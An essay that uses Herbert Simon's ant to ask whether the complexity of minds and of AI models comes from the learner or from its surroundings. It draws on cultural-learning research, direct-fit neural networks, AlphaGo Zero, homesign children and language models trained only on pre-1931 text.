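An ant crossing a beach leaves a crooked track because it goes round pebbles and climbs the steeper ripples of sand at an angle. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, used this example in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). The ant knows roughly where its home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Its path would be hard to describe, but Simon attributes that complexity to the beach rather than to the ant.

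### Simon's ant

Simon concluded that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and proposed that the same is true of people. He knew that an ant's cells are very complicated, but a small robot without that machinery could leave a similar track by following a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round anything it can't climb. His claim is therefore about how much we need to know about a creature to explain its behaviour.

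Simon limited the claim in two ways. He applied it only to thinking, though he believed it held for the whole person. He also counted the information in a person's memory as part of the environment, because thinking adapts to it much as an ant adapts to the sand. That left a small set of fixed limits inside the mind. Simon held that people learn everything else about how they think and solve problems.

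One of Herbert Simon's examples was a puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign digits to the other nine letters, but nobody tries them all. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T is 0, with 1 to carry. In another column, adding E to O gives O, which is possible only if E is 0 or, with a carry, 9. Since T is already 0, E is 9. Two people who solve the puzzle will probably take many of the same steps, because it offers few places to start. We can therefore learn more about the puzzle than about the solvers from their steps, except where they lose track because they can't hold enough partial results in mind.

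The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975), who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, cited the ant hypothesis as an example of how science deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a complete account. A narrower objection is that Simon made his claim hard to refute by counting a person's memory as part of the environment. A chess master and a beginner play very differently from the same board, but Simon would attribute the difference to the environment because the master remembers thousands of positions. His claim is best read as describing the learner apart from what the learner has learned.

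We can test whether the complexity lies in the mind or in its surroundings by changing one and keeping the other the same. Human brains have probably changed little in 50,000 years, while people have gone from hunting and gathering to running airports. Changes in what people learn from one another must account for nearly all of the difference. But when researchers gave a child and a bonobo similar experience with language, the child soon pulled far ahead, so the surroundings can't account for everything.

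### Ability borrowed from text

A language model's surroundings are its training text. Billions of people produced that text, so critics say that the model's ability comes from them. On this view, the success of a simple training recipe shows only that a general learner can absorb what complicated minds have made. The critics are right that a network that writes good essays shows only that the recipe and the text together are enough for writing essays.

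Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to treat them mainly as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, and someone can use it without knowing the details. A large model likewise condenses human writing and lets people reorganise it. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, as well as the people who rated the model's answers during training.

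They write that the relatively simple algorithms behind the models "are not really the key to the models' success". They argue that people can act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals, and that these models can't. They expect that scaling won't close this gap, though they see no reason in principle why some other machine couldn't. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

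One reply is that people borrow most of their abilities too. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to knowledge built up over generations, and much less to individual cleverness. He describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people made cakes from a fern called nardoo. The explorers gathered and ground nardoo themselves but did not follow the full local method of preparing it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

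Henrich also cites a comparison of two-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone. If adults acquire most of their skills this way, a system doesn't lack intelligence merely because it learned its abilities from others. Farrell and colleagues accept much of this, and call the human capacity to learn from others arguably the secret of our evolutionary success. They add that imitation would be pointless if nobody ever invented anything.

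The objection also assumes that a complicated body of text must come from complicated minds, but a simple source can produce something complicated, as Wolfram's rule 30 shows. Culture also accumulates, so a method that each person improves slightly and passes on can become more intricate than anything one person could devise. The intricacy of the text is therefore not proof that the people who wrote it had complicated minds, though they may have.

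A further reply is that models now find results nobody had written down. Farrell and colleagues expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were new or rare in their training data. Mathematical results from 2026 went against this expectation, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check. The models that produced those results also learned partly from whether their own attempts worked, which was information not found in any human text. The article did predict that models might find connections invisible to any single person, so new discoveries don't refute all of it. But the comparison with library catalogues now understates what models do, since a catalogue can't prove a theorem.

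### Fitting a rich world

Unlike Simon's ant, which does not absorb the beach it crosses, a learner may absorb a great deal of its surroundings, and the world's complexity would then be in the mind as well. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and artificial neural networks both learn this way. Each uses a huge number of adjustable connections to match a rich world closely, without first looking for the simple rules behind what it observes.

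A small network with about 180,600 weights illustrates the idea. It was trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, a smooth curve that rises and falls at regular intervals, with x between −5 and 5. The network then predicted new points in that range about as well as the exact formula would. Outside the range, the formula still works, but the network failed badly because it had fitted the stretch of curve in its training data without learning the rule.

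Hasson and colleagues then changed the curve so that it followed the sine wave in the middle and wandered arbitrarily elsewhere, and trained the network on 30,000 points from the whole range. The network accurately predicted new points across that range. A formula for the sine wave would have failed on most of this curve. They think the real world is more like the second curve, because few of the things people deal with follow a short formula. A learner with enough experience rarely has to go beyond the range it knows.

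They list five conditions for this kind of learning to work:

- The world has a stable structure.
- The learner samples it widely and densely.
- The learner has enough adjustable connections to capture that structure.
- Training rewards the right things.
- Something stops the learner from fitting accidents in its data.

One experiment shows how much a network's success depends on the world it learns from. Researchers trained a network to label pictures, and it learned to label new ones correctly. When they shuffled the labels so that these no longer matched the pictures, the same network memorised nearly all of them but could not usefully label new pictures. The network and the learning method were identical in both cases, so its ability to generalise depended on a pattern linking the pictures to their labels.

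The approach also explains some human limits. A face-recognition network with 140 million parameters learned from 200 million photographs of 8 million people, and could then tell apart people it had never seen. Hasson and colleagues say that the same network does worse with East Asian faces if it is trained only on Western ones, a bias shared by people with similar experience. They add that people are good at recognising the roughly 5,000 faces they know but much worse with strangers. We would expect this if people had fitted their own surroundings and had no general theory of faces.

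Whether this makes minds simple depends on whether we are describing how they learn or what learning produces. Hasson and colleagues find "a surprising simplicity in the design specifications" of both kinds of network, and they compare learning with evolution. Natural selection needs only a few principles, including variation, inheritance and selection, yet it produced animals as complex as whales. Similarly, a short account might explain how a brain learns to fit the world closely, even though the result of that learning fills about 300 million adjustable connections in every cubic millimetre of cortex.

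*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* makes the same distinction. Its simulations suggest that this kind of fitting is a workable way to learn to see. The models have millions of parameters, but the paper calls them conceptually simple because the fitting process is generic.

A network that fits its data closely can also learn a general rule. The small network that learned clock arithmetic, for example, ended up with a general trigonometric method. Hasson and colleagues argue that a rule like this comes from the training data and is not a meaningful property of the network. They seem right about the rule's origin, and this agrees with Simon's view. But once the network has learned the rule, it uses the rule to work out the answer.

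The distinction between working inside and outside the range of experience is also hard to apply to language. The range for the sine wave is a pair of numbers, but nobody can say in advance which questions fall inside the range of a model that has read trillions of words. If the model proves a new theorem, a defender of the theory could always say that the theorem must have been inside the range, so the theory makes firm predictions only where someone can mark the boundary beforehand.

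### Learners cut off from human examples

If a learner's ability comes from its surroundings, removing part of those surroundings should remove part of the ability. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. In its first three days it played 4.9 million games and worked out many of the corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, though it later dropped some of them for variations of its own. Simon remarked that another small creature with the same home might take much the same path as the ant. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero and generations of human players found some of the same sequences.

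AlphaGo Zero's learning method can be described briefly, and so can its surroundings, since the rules of Go fit on a page. Its skill came from a vast amount of computing. So complexity can come from working out the consequences of simple rules, even when neither the mind nor its surroundings are complex to begin with. But no set of rules determines whether a joke is funny or an apology sincere, so a machine can't learn to judge these things by playing against itself without information about people.

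Some deaf children grow up in hearing families who don't sign, so they get almost no usable language. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has found that these children invent gestures and combine them in consistent orders, and that their gestures are more structured than their mothers'. From the late 1970s, schools in Managua, Nicaragua, brought many such children together. The children created a shared sign language, and younger arrivals made its grammar more systematic.

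Other abilities did not develop in the same way. In 2011 Goldin-Meadow and colleagues reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a shared language. These adults had jobs and handled money, but they couldn't reliably match the number of objects in one set to the number in another when there were more than three. Exact counting seems to depend heavily on learning number words or something similar, even though it feels like a basic part of human reason.

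Untrained language models never invent a language, so children who invent one through gestures bring something the networks lack. It need not be knowledge of grammar. The children also have bodies, families and a strong wish to be understood, and a habit of mentioning who acts before what they do could produce some of the order in their gestures.

Researchers can restrict the text that a language model learns from. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and a twin with the same design trained on modern web pages with the same amount of computing. The two did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic. The twin did much better on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead.

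The largest difference was in programming. Levine and colleagues showed each model a few short Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. The modern model did much better because its training text included web pages with code. Every problem that the old-text model solved needed only a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In its best solution, given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the function that moves the letters back by changing a plus sign to a minus. Both models used the same learner, so the gap must come from the text they were trained on.

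Old text can also be used to test whether a model can go beyond its culture. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would show that the writings of the time and a general learner were enough. Failure would mean little at present, because talkie is much smaller than GPT-3 and its text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on uncorrected scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained with the same amount of computing on text transcribed by people.

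Keeping out later knowledge is hard, since an old book may carry a modern introduction or a wrong date. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about the New Deal, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks, made up of questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests that later text got into its training data.

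Modern knowledge can also leak in after the main training. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they concede that this shaped its behaviour. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, argue that researchers must therefore check the finished system as well as its training text. They add that telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove its modern knowledge.

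The developer of GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, has tried to train a model to reason beyond nineteenth-century physics. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, this version was trained on observations that the old physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and had to work out why the old theory failed. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the training data for the project's standard base model included some later text, so any success would be hard to interpret. The training also revealed part of the answer, because someone who knew the later physics had chosen the observations that mattered.

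Open problems in mathematics avoid leaks, since a model can't have read a proof that doesn't exist. By that standard, every model that solves one has done what Hassabis asked of a model trained only on text up to 1911. But people had already stated the Riemann hypothesis and spent more than a century building the theory around it, whereas Einstein first had to decide that gravity needed a new theory.
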